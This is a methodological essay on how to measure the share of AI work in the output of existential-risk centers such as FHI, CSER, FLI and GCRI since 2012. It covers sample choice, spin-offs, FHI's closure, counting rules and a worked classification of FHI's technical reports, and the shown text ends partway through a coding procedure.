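# Measuring how much of existential-risk centers' output has gone to AI since 2012

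## The centers and the claim that they turned to AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most organizations that work on dangers of this size focus on one, such as nuclear war or climate change, but a few set out to study all of them together. Four of the best known are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and two in the United States, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). Observers of the field often say that these centers have turned into centers for the study of artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone can check this claim by counting what the centers produce, provided it is clear what they worked on at first and what "turned into" means.

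### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI. Under this definition, the bad outcome must either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but that humanity could recover from it, so it falls outside the definition.

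Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk, covering any risk of death or severe loss of well-being for a large part of humanity, whether or not it causes extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a survey by 25 experts, included AI alongside natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and social collapse.

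The centers do not all use "existential risk" and related terms in the same way. Seth Baum, who runs GCRI, told an online audience that his institute uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean a catastrophe that could do major permanent harm, which Baum (2015) called similar to some uses of "existential risk". At CSER, the co-founder Huw Price, a philosopher, at first limited the term to risks from human activity. In *My Route to Existential Risk*, Price (2013) used it to mean roughly the catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault". Yet when the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviewed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, he gave an asteroid impact as his example. This small inconsistency affects a count of the centers' output, because a paper on asteroids is a side interest under Price's definition but core work under the broader one.

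### What each center set out to study

FHI opened in 2005 with three years of funding and closed in April 2024. It always worked on more than risk. According to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by the researcher Anders Sandberg (2024), its first large project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Over the next few years it developed three interests: technologies that could change the human condition, global catastrophic and existential risks, and methods for reasoning about very uncertain questions. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on catastrophic risk.

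Sandberg also collected the goals that FHI posted on its website between 2005 and 2020. None of them mentions AI or any other particular risk, and the wording stays as general as "big picture questions for humanity." FHI's mission statements therefore show no pivot towards AI, although Sandberg himself dates one to 2011.

Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER with rather different worries. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan in November 2012, it listed dangers ranging from biotechnology and nanotechnology to extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". Most of the announcement was about AI, although the word "even" makes it sound like an afterthought. It opened with the mathematician Jack Good's 1965 speculation about an ultra-intelligent machine and went on to Tallinn's remark that in pessimistic moments he thought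 an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. The center therefore had a broad mandate, but its publicity emphasized AI from the start.

Rees, by contrast, focused mostly on biotechnology in his work, according to Price. In 2026 he told the magazine *Physics Today* that his worst nightmares were still an engineered pandemic and the collapse of electricity and internet networks. The article, *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026), places CSER among "a handful of centers" that take on several existential risks.

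The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) divides its research into biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general, according to its *About us* page. It chose biorisk and climate change as the two topics to discuss in depth at its tenth-anniversary panel, according to *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021). In May 2026 it launched an open course on nuclear weapons, according to the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. These examples show that CSER still works on subjects other than AI, but not what share of its work they make up, and a critic could list just as many AI workshops.

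FLI, founded in 2014, is a grantmaker and advocate more than a research center. Volunteers ran it at first, but it now has more than twenty full-time staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking, according to its *About us* page. Its mission is to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Its *Cause areas* page lists four such risks, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. *Our mission* gives AI more weight, with advanced AI and militarized AI as two of the four current priorities, alongside nuclear war and "new pro-social platforms". It also lists climate change, biological risk and biodiversity as further topics.

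The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have shifted little toward AI, because it was already focused on AI early on. An undated directory profile, *Future of Life Institute*, with text that evidently dates from the institute's volunteer period, describes it as working on existential risks in general and "currently focusing" on human-level AI. The profile is weak evidence because it is undated, but FLI's first grant round, in 2015, was also for AI research.

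The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is the smallest of the four centers and in some ways the most general. Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the professional body for people who study risk of every kind. GCRI describes itself as a think tank that connects scholarship with practice in government and industry. Its flagship project is an "integrated assessment", which studies all the global catastrophic risks within one framework to estimate the total risk and see which parts are most worrying. Baum has presented the project at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with an emphasis on AI, in a talk listed as *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*. On his website, Baum (2026) gives climate change, nuclear war and runaway AI as examples of the threats he has spent his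 career on.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that the centers became AI organizations, meaning that AI now makes up most of what a center does but did not at the start. "Most" can reasonably mean more than half, although any such threshold is a convention. The weak claim is only that AI work grew faster than the centers' other work, which could be true of a center where AI is still a minor subject.

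The distinction is useful because the four centers have very different histories. If FLI concentrated on AI from its first years, it may well be an AI organization today without having become one, and the strong claim fails for FLI on its second condition. FHI raises another difficulty because it worked on enhancement ethics in its early years. A growing AI program there could have displaced that work and left work on pandemics or nuclear war untouched, which is not what people usually mean when they complain that AI has crowded out the other risks. Whether a focus on AI is wise is a separate question from either claim.

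### Why more AI papers need not mean a larger share

Both forms of the claim are about proportions. A center's AI share is the fraction of its output in a given period that counts as AI work. Output can mean papers, staff, money or communications. If a center publishes 10 papers in one year, 5 of them on AI, and 25 papers some years later, 10 of them on AI, its number of AI papers has doubled but its AI share has fallen from 50% to 40%.

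| | Earlier year | Later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers | 5 | 10 |
| Other papers | 5 | 15 |
| All papers | 10 | 25 |
| AI share | 50% | 40% |

The number of AI papers doubled, but the AI share fell by ten percentage points because the number of other papers tripled. If a center produces *A* items on AI and *N* on everything else, its AI share is *A* / (*A* + *N*). If it starts with some of both, the share rises exactly when *A* grows by a larger factor than *N*, which is the weak claim restated. In the example, the center published 15 other papers in the later year, so it would have needed at least 16 AI papers to bring its AI share above one half.

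A center that shrinks from 25 papers, 10 of them on AI, to 10 papers, 5 of them on AI, has halved its AI output but raised its AI share from 40% to 50%. This may have happened at FHI, which lost many of its researchers in its last years.

Shares at small centers also swing easily. At a center that publishes 10 papers a year, reclassifying one paper changes the share by ten percentage points, and many papers could be classified either way. Daniel Holz, who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, told Feder that worries about AI are generally about "AI plus something else", such as AI and nuclear command, or AI and disinformation. The rule for classifying such mixed work can decide the result.

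Growth in AI safety research therefore does not show whether these centers turned to AI. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity since 2015, but they examined only that field's literature and did not count what the same institutions were publishing on volcanoes or viruses.

### Why 2012, 2015 and 2022

By the end of 2012 FHI and GCRI were operating and Cambridge had announced CSER, so three of the four centers existed at least on paper. Starting in 2012 leaves a few years of baseline before the first date at which people say things changed. It also fits the periodization in *Timeline of AI safety*, which puts the founding of FHI and GCRI in an early phase with close ties to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and begins a "mainstreaming" phase in 2013. But FHI had already begun its pivot to AI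 by 2012, so an FHI series that starts that year will understate the change.

The case for 2015 rests on several events close together. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, became a bestseller in 2014. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. CSER helped to organize it, FHI took part, and thousands of researchers signed the open letter that came out of it. FLI made its first grants later that year, including $1.8 million to FHI researchers. But CSER's first postdoctoral researchers also arrived that September, so part of any jump soon afterwards in the four centers' combined number of papers will come from CSER beginning to publish, on all its subjects.

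The second date comes from an event outside the centers, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. AI became a matter of general public concern within months, and in March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Timeline of AI safety* also ends its mainstreaming phase in 2022. Any effect on the centers should appear from 2023 onwards, and later still in journal papers, which take time to write and review. FHI provides little evidence about this period because it closed in April 2024.

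Both dates are candidates for a turning point, meaning a date when the level or slope of an AI share changes by more than chance would explain. An important event in a given year is only a reason to look for a change there.

### Four things to count

Papers are the obvious thing to count, and they measure finished work. Staffing shows what a center is able to do next, whether or not it has produced anything yet. Money reflects a center's resources, and FLI both receives grants and gives them. Public communications, such as newsletters, open letters and press coverage, show how a center presents itself to the public.

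The four measures need not agree. Publications trail hiring, often by years. FHI won a grant of £13.3 million in 2018, but Sandberg reports that a large part of it was never spent because the university faculty that housed the institute limited its hiring. Communications can come before research, as at CSER, where launch publicity emphasized AI nearly three years before the first postdocs started. Counting papers will capture little of FLI's work, because most of its staff do something else. If the AI share rises on all four measures at a center, the claim is well supported there. If it rises only in communications, the likelier explanation is that journalists and the public became interested in AI.

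No published series appears to cover all four centers, let alone on all four measures. The evidence has to come, center by center, from publication lists, staff pages, grant records, annual reports and archived newsletters, which were not made for comparison. GCRI's list of recent annual reports covers 2018 to 2023 and FLI's covers 2022 to 2024, so neither includes 2015.

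## Choosing which centers to count and handling spin-offs and closures

Before collecting these records, a measurer has to decide which organizations to count. This choice can determine the result, because a sample with enough AI organizations will have a high AI share whatever the older centers did. The measurer also needs a rule for centers that split, share staff or close, since all three have happened since 2012.

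### A test for inclusion

The claim is about centers with a broad purpose, so the sample should include only centers that had one at the start. A workable test is whether a center's stated mandate covered several catastrophic risks, not just AI, at the end of 2012, or at its opening if it opened later. The evidence should date from that time, because organizations rewrite their web pages.

| Organization | Existed at the end of 2012? | Early mandate | Result |
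| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | Yes | "Big picture questions", with a program on global catastrophic risk | Passes |
| CSER | Announced, not yet staffed | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate, AI | Passes |
| GCRI | Yes | All global catastrophic risks together | Passes |
| FLI | No | Existential risks in general, with AI as the current focus | Passes narrowly |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | No | Food supply after very large disasters | Passes, but suits a wider sample |
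| Global Priorities Institute | No | How to do the most good | Fails |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yes | AI | Fails |

FHI qualifies only on a generous reading, because its posted goals name no particular risk. But it ran a program on global catastrophic risk, which Sandberg mentions in connection with a network that brought scientific expertise to insurers. A standing program seems as good evidence of a mandate as stated goals, and probably better.

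The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a nonprofit that works on keeping people fed after catastrophes such as a nuclear winter. Its mandate covers more than one hazard, so it meets the test. But it focuses on food, and its AI share will probably stay near zero whatever happens elsewhere in the field. Including it would lower the combined share and add little evidence about whether generalists changed their priorities, so it fits better in a second, wider sample used to check the main one.

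The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford narrowly fails to qualify as an existential-risk center, because its philosophers and economists studied the broader question of how to do the most good with limited resources. Some of its output is still relevant to this measurement, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper on existential risk and economic growth.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest center to exclude. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up AI, and by 2005 it had moved to the risks of AI. It has always worked on AI, so it cannot have turned to AI since 2012. Including it would raise the combined AI share in every year. It could also create a false turning point, because donations to MIRI grew in 2014 and 2015, and a growing organization with an AI share near 100% pulls the average up.

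### The bias from choosing by today's subject

A center's present work affects whether it appears on a current list of existential-risk organizations. Because present work is also what we are measuring, starting from such a list and tracing each center backwards could bias the results, although it would be easier.

Suppose ten centers of equal size each had an AI share of 30% in 2012, and by 2026 five had risen to 60% and five had fallen to 10%. The share for all ten would have risen from 30% to 35%. Counting only the centers now prominent in AI would show the share doubling, while counting only those that still look like generalists would show it falling by two thirds. A list drawn up today would also leave out FHI, which no longer exists.

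### How AI work leaves a center

Sandberg describes FHI's practice of taking up a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible, attracting people to it and then leaving it to others. Some of this work was not about AI, such as FHI's research with the reinsurer Amlin on systemic risk in insurance, which went to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. An earlier case was closer to AI. In a program on future technology that began in 2011, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, and other Oxford programs continued that research.

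The largest departure was the Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI to set up in 2017. It became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 as an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). On its website, GovAI traces its origins to both the Oxford program and a group that started at Yale in 2016.

Accounts of why GovAI left differ slightly. Sandberg says the team wanted to escape the restrictions of the Philosophy Faculty. In announcing the change, GovAI said that Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at the AI company DeepMind, that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that the group's status at the university depended on him. It added that it had already been considering a nonprofit for the lower administrative overhead. Neither account involves FHI deciding to do less AI work, but GovAI's departure would still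 lower FHI's AI share.

The drop can be large. Suppose a center publishes 40 items a year, 24 of them on AI, and a team responsible for 12 of the AI items leaves. The center now has 12 AI items out of 28, so its AI share has fallen from 60% to 43% although nobody has changed subject. GovAI expected its core research to stay largely the same after its move. Its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, listed 24 publications by the team for 2021, not counting those of outside affiliates. Including or excluding that many publications makes a big difference for an institute that had about 40 staff at its peak.

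That list also shows how easy it is to count the same item several times. It includes the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Sandberg treats the report as FHI's work too, and Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote it, was at CSER. The chapter can reasonably appear in each center's series, but it should count only once in a combined total.

### The two Cambridge centers

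At Cambridge, AI work mostly grew alongside the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) rather than moving out of it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in October 2016 with £10 million over ten years and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, according to Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. CSER says it launched CFI, while Sandberg, writing about Oxford, places CFI among the projects that grew out of FHI's work on AI risk. Both accounts can be right, but anyone who counts spin-offs with their parent centers has to assign CFI to CSER or FHI, or divide it between them.

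Much of CFI's research would not count as work on catastrophe. According to an early announcement on the Future of Life Institute's website, CFI would have a broader remit than CSER's "focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence" and would include nearer-term problems such as lethal autonomous weapons. Counting all of CFI's output as CSER's would therefore raise CSER's AI share partly through research that CSER might never have done.

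Since November 2023 the two centers have been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also houses the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), according to the institute's *About* page. Counting the institute as one unit would combine two AI centers with one general one, CSER, whose work on volcanoes or pandemics would then be a small part of the total. But CSER still has its own director. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who took over in March 2025, studies nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, according to the institute's *Sonja Amadae* profile.

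The staff are harder to separate. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page has 53 entries and generally attaches a researcher to one center, which makes the division look cleaner than it is:

- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director, appears under CFI in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* entry but as a CSER research affiliate in CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy.
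- John Burden has research posts at both centers and a fellowship at CHIA, according to CHIA's *John Burden*.
- Belfield spent at least six years at CSER, and the University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* page puts him under CFI.
- Martina Kunz is on two undated member lists, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* and the one that CSaP keeps for CFI.
- Jess Whittlestone belonged to both centers before she left to become head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as CLTR announced.

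All five work mainly on AI, as expected, since CFI studies only AI. So the way shared staff are counted changes CSER's number of AI papers but hardly changes its number of papers on other subjects. The two centers also run a joint program, AI: Futures and Responsibility, whose papers belong equally to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year CSER has 14 papers on other subjects, 2 AI papers of its own and 8 AI papers from a joint program. Its AI share is 42% if the joint papers count in full, 30% if they count as half, and 13% if they do not count.

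### Three ways to treat a spin-off

| Treatment | GovAI from 2021 | CFI from 2016 | What the result describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the legal body | Outside FHI's count | Outside CSER's count | What the named center does |
| Follow the people | Split among wherever former FHI staff went | Split according to each person's history | What the center's researchers went on to do |
| Keep the spin-off with its parent | Inside FHI's count | Inside CSER's count, perhaps partly FHI's | What the center's programs grew into |

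Following the legal body is the simplest option. "Legal body" is a slightly loose term, because FHI was a unit of a university and CSER still is, but anyone can reproduce the count from the affiliations printed on papers. The weakness, as the GovAI case shows, is that a center can build a large AI program and then show a falling AI share because the program did well enough to spin off.

Following the people avoids this, but it requires a career history for every researcher, and some careers are hard to classify. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and few people would want to count a company's papers as the output of an existential-risk center. Ó hÉigeartaigh has had ties to nearly every center in the sample. He managed an Oxford technology program from 2011 to 2014, ran CSER, and helped to set up a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI strategy and then CFI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for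 the Future of Intelligence's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He also advises GCRI, according to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*. When the historian Matthew Connelly became director of CSER in 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on to concentrate more on AI governance and safety, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *New CSER Director*. A count by institution would miss his move towards AI unless his papers changed too.

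Counting a spin-off's output with its parent's credits the center for what it started, but there is no obvious date to stop. GovAI raised $3.8 million around the time it left FHI and planned to hire, so within a few years much of its output would come from people who had never worked at FHI. FHI itself closed in 2024, leaving no center to attribute the later output to. The same rule also has to apply to every spin-off, whatever its subject. Adding GovAI's output to FHI's count but leaving out the insurance research would overstate the AI share. FLI's money raises a similar problem, because FLI has transferred funds to related bodies.

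The main series should probably follow the legal body, since that requires the fewest judgments. A second series can count each spin-off with its parent for a fixed period, perhaps three years, and then drop it. The second series will probably show a higher AI share for FHI after 2021. If both series rise, the conclusion does not depend on how spin-offs are treated, but if they move in different directions, the reader should see both. Papers with authors at both Cambridge centers can count as half for each.

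### FHI's closure and the composition effect

A closure is harder to handle than a spin-off because all of a center's work, on AI and on other topics, disappears from the count. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the Philosophy Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. It had been losing researchers since a hiring freeze began in 2020. Sandberg reports that staff lost the ability to update FHI's website in 2022, so a publication list taken from the site will miss work from FHI's last two years.

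FHI committed to AI early and heavily, so its closure can lower the centers' combined AI share even while each remaining center moves towards AI. This is a composition effect, a change in a combined share caused by centers entering, leaving or changing size. In an invented example, three centers, including FHI, are active in year A, and FHI has closed by year B.

| | Items in year A | AI share in year A | AI share in year B |
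| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | 40 | 60% | closed |
| CSER | 40 | 30% | 40% |
| GCRI | 20 | 30% | 40% |
| Combined | 100 | 42% | 40% |

In year A the three centers produced 24, 12 and 6 AI items, or 42 out of 100 items. In year B the two centers still open each had an AI share of 40%, so their combined share was also 40%, however many items each produced. The combined share fell by two percentage points, although both of those centers had raised their own shares by ten points.

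The two effects separate neatly. Let *S* be the combined share and *C* the share for the surviving centers alone. Then

*S*(B) − *S*(A) = [*C*(B) − *C*(A)] + [*C*(A) − *S*(A)]

No center enters between the two years, so *S*(B) equals *C*(B). The first bracket is the change among the survivors, 40 − 30 = +10 points. The second is the effect of FHI's exit, 30 − 42 = −12 points. The sum is −2 points. The exit effect also equals FHI's weight in year A times the survivors' share minus FHI's share, or 0.4 × (30 − 60) = −12. It is large because FHI was big and unusually focused on AI.

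Adding a new center has the opposite effect. FLI joins the sample in 2014 with much of its attention already on AI, so it could push the combined share up just before the suspected turning point of 2015. Changes in the centers' relative output also affect the combined share. If one center has an AI share of 20% and another of equal size has 60%, the combined share is 40%. If the second center doubles its output and neither center's AI share changes, the combined share rises to 47%.

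An unweighted average of the centers' shares does not solve the problem. In the example, it is 40% in both years, even though the surviving centers' share rose ten points. The same data can therefore give a two-point fall, no change or a ten-point rise, depending on the method used to combine them.

A measurer should therefore present each center's own series first, then any combined figure both with and without FHI. The version without FHI should exclude it from every year. Dropping it only from 2024 onwards would make its closure look like a move away from AI, as in the first calculation.

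## Deciding what counts as AI work

After choosing the centers, a researcher has to decide which of their output is AI work. This involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is which subjects count as AI, and the second is how much an item counts when AI is only one of its subjects. A paper on software that warns of missile attacks raises both, because the researcher has to decide whether such software is AI and, if it is, whether the paper is about AI or about nuclear war.

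### Three scopes

The narrow scope covers only risk from advanced AI (systems that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work) and research on making such systems safe and governing them. The medium scope covers any study of AI, including its effects on jobs, the ethics of existing systems, and new machine-learning methods. The wide scope adds whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a nervous system into software), the moral status of digital minds, and decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) when the researchers had AI in mind.

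FHI worked on all of these. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a report there on China's AI capabilities, which is clearly within the medium scope. It belongs in the narrow scope only if competition between countries counts as part of the risk. Sandberg also describes a 2023 paper by Patrick Butlin and others on how to judge whether an AI system is conscious. It is about the possible welfare of machines, not the danger they pose, so it fits the medium scope but not the narrow one. FHI's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation counts only under the wide scope.

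FHI's own headings only partly support the wide scope. Sandberg groups AI safety, AI governance, brain emulation and digital minds under "Technology". But he puts decision theory under a separate heading with forecasting and the study of bias, even though he notes that some of FHI's safety work drew on decision theory.

The medium scope is probably the best choice for a main series, because a coder only has to identify what an item is about. The narrow scope is closer to an existential-risk center's mission, so a second series using it would show whether growth came from research on catastrophe or from AI ethics in general. The wide scope is the hardest to apply, because a coder has to judge whether the researchers did the work "with AI in mind".

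### Four rules for mixed work

Under the AI-only rule, an item counts as AI work only if AI is its sole subject. Under the primary-topic rule, it counts if AI is its main subject. The equal-split rule divides an item equally among its subjects, so a paper on AI and one other risk counts as half an item of AI work. Under the any-AI rule, an item counts in full if AI is one of its subjects. The same rules work for grants, measured in money instead of items.

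Of the four rules, the AI-only rule always gives the lowest AI share and the any-AI rule the highest, though rules can tie. The primary-topic and equal-split results fall between them, in either order. The gap between the lowest and highest shares equals the share of items that combine AI with another topic, so the choice of rule makes little difference for a center that does little mixed work.

Some items are hard to classify under almost any rule. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), FHI's best-known survey of existential risks, puts the risk from AI at about one in ten over the next century, higher than any other single risk. But the book covers existential risk in general, so it counts as 0 under the primary-topic rule and 1 under the any-AI rule. Under the equal-split rule, its score depends on how many risks the coder lists, with six giving 0.17 and ten giving 0.10.

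Papers on AI and biotechnology, or on AI in nuclear command, are the "AI plus something else" that Holz described. An equal split gives each topic 0.5. The primary-topic rule is harder to apply, because AI is the cause and a pandemic or nuclear war is the harm, and either could be the main subject. A codebook can break the tie by counting a paper as AI work if AI developers would have to act on its recommendations, but not if biology laboratories or military commanders would. This is somewhat arbitrary, but two people can apply it and get the same answer.

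*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues) describes a general framework for classifying risks, developed by researchers mostly at CSER. The framework sorts catastrophes by the "critical systems" they would damage and by how the harm spreads, for example through biological or digital replicators. A digital replicator could be a computer virus or an AI that copies itself. The framework is not about AI, but under the any-AI rule it would count as AI work if the text discusses AI as an example.

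Shackelford and colleagues' own paper uses AI only as a research tool. The team, based at CSER, built a bibliography of research on existential risk and trained a neural network to pick out relevant abstracts. The title includes "machine learning", but the paper is about the literature on existential risk, so it should count as 0 under every rule. The codebook needs to state this because anyone working from titles would count the paper as AI work.

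| Item | AI-only | Primary-topic | Equal-split | Any-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Precipice* | 0 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 1 |
| Paper on AI and biotechnology | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paper on AI in nuclear command | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| General framework for classifying risks | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 or 1 |
| Bibliography built with machine learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI share of the five | 0% | 0% to 40% | 22% to 25% | 60% to 80% |

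A center that published only these five items could have an AI share anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on the counting rule. Equal split is the most stable rule for these cases because a disagreement about one item changes the share only a little. But it gives a page on AI the same weight as a chapter on pandemics, so the codebook has to set a minimum for what counts as a subject. A reasonable minimum is that the title, the abstract or a section heading names the subject.

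The choice of rule can also determine whether AI's share appears to rise or fall. Suppose a center publishes 100 papers in each of two periods. In the earlier period, 20 are purely about AI and 5 combine AI with one other risk. In the later period, the numbers are 15 and 25. The AI share falls from 20% to 15% under the AI-only rule, but rises from 25% to 40% under the any-AI rule and from 22.5% to 27.5% under equal split. This could plausibly happen at a center whose biologists start writing about AI.

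A coder who records each item's scope, full list of subjects and main subject can apply any of the twelve combinations of scope and rule later. A sensible headline figure uses the medium scope and the primary-topic rule, with the AI-only and any-AI figures as its lower and upper limits.

### FHI's technical reports as a worked example

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page lists all 26 of the institute's technical reports, 21 of them dated 2012 or later. That is few enough to classify by hand. Judging by titles alone, four of the 21 (19%) concern advanced AI:

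- *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a model of competition between teams developing AI
- *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), on safe access to superintelligent problem-solving
- *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016)
- *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019)

The medium scope adds *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018) and *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), bringing the total to six papers (29%). The wide scope adds three more whose titles suggest digital copies, artificial agents or decision theory: *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012) and *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). This brings the total to nine (43%).

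Reading the doubtful reports changes some of these judgments. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports on 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, collected to test whether a person's quick answer to a question helps predict their answer after deliberation. Its suggested applications include medical advice and academic reviewing. The introduction also connects the problem to long-term AI safety, because a system that imitates people's considered decisions might stay aligned with what they want. The report stays in the medium scope because one paragraph on safety is not enough to make it the main subject, though a coder with a looser standard could reasonably move it to the narrow scope.

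Eric Drexler's *QNRs* (2021) proposes a way for machines to represent language in a form richer than words. He argues that it could make AI systems more capable, easier to interpret and more reliable. Safety researchers want interpretable and reliable systems, but the abstract does not mention risk, so *QNRs* also stays in the medium scope.

The wide group is less accurate, because it includes two reports that never mention AI and should be removed. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proves that something with a fixed chance of destruction in each period can have a non-zero chance of lasting forever if the number of independent copies grows with the logarithm of time. It applies this result to people and stored information. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) uses "agents" to mean any decision-makers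 who could each carry out a policy alone, and shows that none of them gains by departing from the best strategy they can all share.

The 2017 report is harder to classify. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) asks how someone should act when they cannot tell which of several identical copies they are. He applies the answer to the Doomsday argument, which infers a high risk of human extinction from our position in history, and concludes that it gives no extra reason for fear. This is existential-risk research without AI, but Armstrong presents his theory as a special case of updateless and functional decision theory, and researchers concerned with AI safety did much to develop both.

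If that link is enough, Armstrong (2016), in *Anthropics*, also counts despite its less revealing title, because it too deals with copies of agents and whether they regard their decisions as linked. The wide scope then has eight reports (38%). If the coder requires the text itself to connect the work to AI, both reports are excluded and the wide scope has the same six as the medium one.

The coder could also classify reports by the researcher's job. FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, according to Sandberg, and he wrote or co-wrote all four of the reports on copies and identical agents. All four would then count as done with AI in mind, bringing the total to ten (48%). This seems a poor rule because it would count anything a safety researcher writes as AI work, but a coder who knows the field may follow it without noticing.

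A report can also cover AI without mentioning it in the title. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might arrive early, because more people will be available to work on the later ones. He calls AI risk "a major application" and argues that the world may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon. The report is mixed work, as is FHI's 2024 final report, which has sections on AI alongside many others.

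The table gives the corrected counts. The equal-split column counts Cotton-Barratt's report as 0.5 and the final report as about 0.1. Armstrong's two reports on copies of agents remain in doubt, and the wide row includes them.

| Scope | AI-only or primary-topic | Equal-split | Any-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 4 (19%) | 4.6 (22%) | 6 (29%) |
| Medium | 6 (29%) | 6.6 (31%) | 8 (38%) |
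| Wide | 8 (38%) | 8.6 (41%) | 10 (48%) |

The any-AI figures are minimums, since AI could also come up in general reports such as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Scope matters more than the counting rule here. Widening the scope doubles the primary-topic share, while switching from the AI-only to the any-AI rule adds about ten percentage points. The rule's smaller effect is expected with so few mixed reports, and at CSER the rule could easily matter more than scope.

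None of these figures is a good estimate of FHI's overall AI share. FHI issued papers as technical reports when they were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal, so the series leaves out most of what the institute published. Allan Dafoe, who set up FHI's largest team, is not a named author of any of the 26 reports. The same page also lists 13 other papers rescued from FHI's website. Judged by title under the medium scope, six of those 13 (46%) are about AI, compared with 29% of the technical reports.

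Some papers also have more than one possible date. *Racing to the Precipice* was a report in 2013 and a journal article in 2016, so the version counted determines whether it falls before or after 2015. FHI numbered *Anthropics* among its 2012 reports, but a library catalogue dates it to 2016. The series has 21 items, so one such choice can noticeably affect a before-and-after test.

### A codebook and two coders

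The judgments above came from reading and arguing about each report, which is impractical for hundreds of papers and hard for others to repeat. The usual remedy is a codebook, a set of written instructions for coders on what to record and how to handle doubtful cases.

A codebook for AI work could follow the model of Shackelford and colleagues, who defined a catastrophic risk as one that causes at least about 10 million deaths and required a paper to be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. They also gave examples of what to include in the bibliography, such as a paper on the probability that an asteroid kills everyone, and what to exclude, such as one on the geological traces of a past impact. The codebook could likewise list a paper on losing control of an AI system as narrow scope, one on bias in hiring software as medium scope only, and the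 machine-learning bibliography as out of scope. It should also specify how much of each item to read. The FHI reports show that titles are not enough, and the abstract plus the introduction is a reasonable minimum.

The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. Two coders try the codebook on 20 or 30 items, compare results and rewrite any instruction they understood differently.
2. Each codes the full set, or a large random sample of it, without seeing the other's codes. Items appear in random order, with the center's name and the year removed where possible, so that a coder who expects a jump in 2015 cannot help to produce one.
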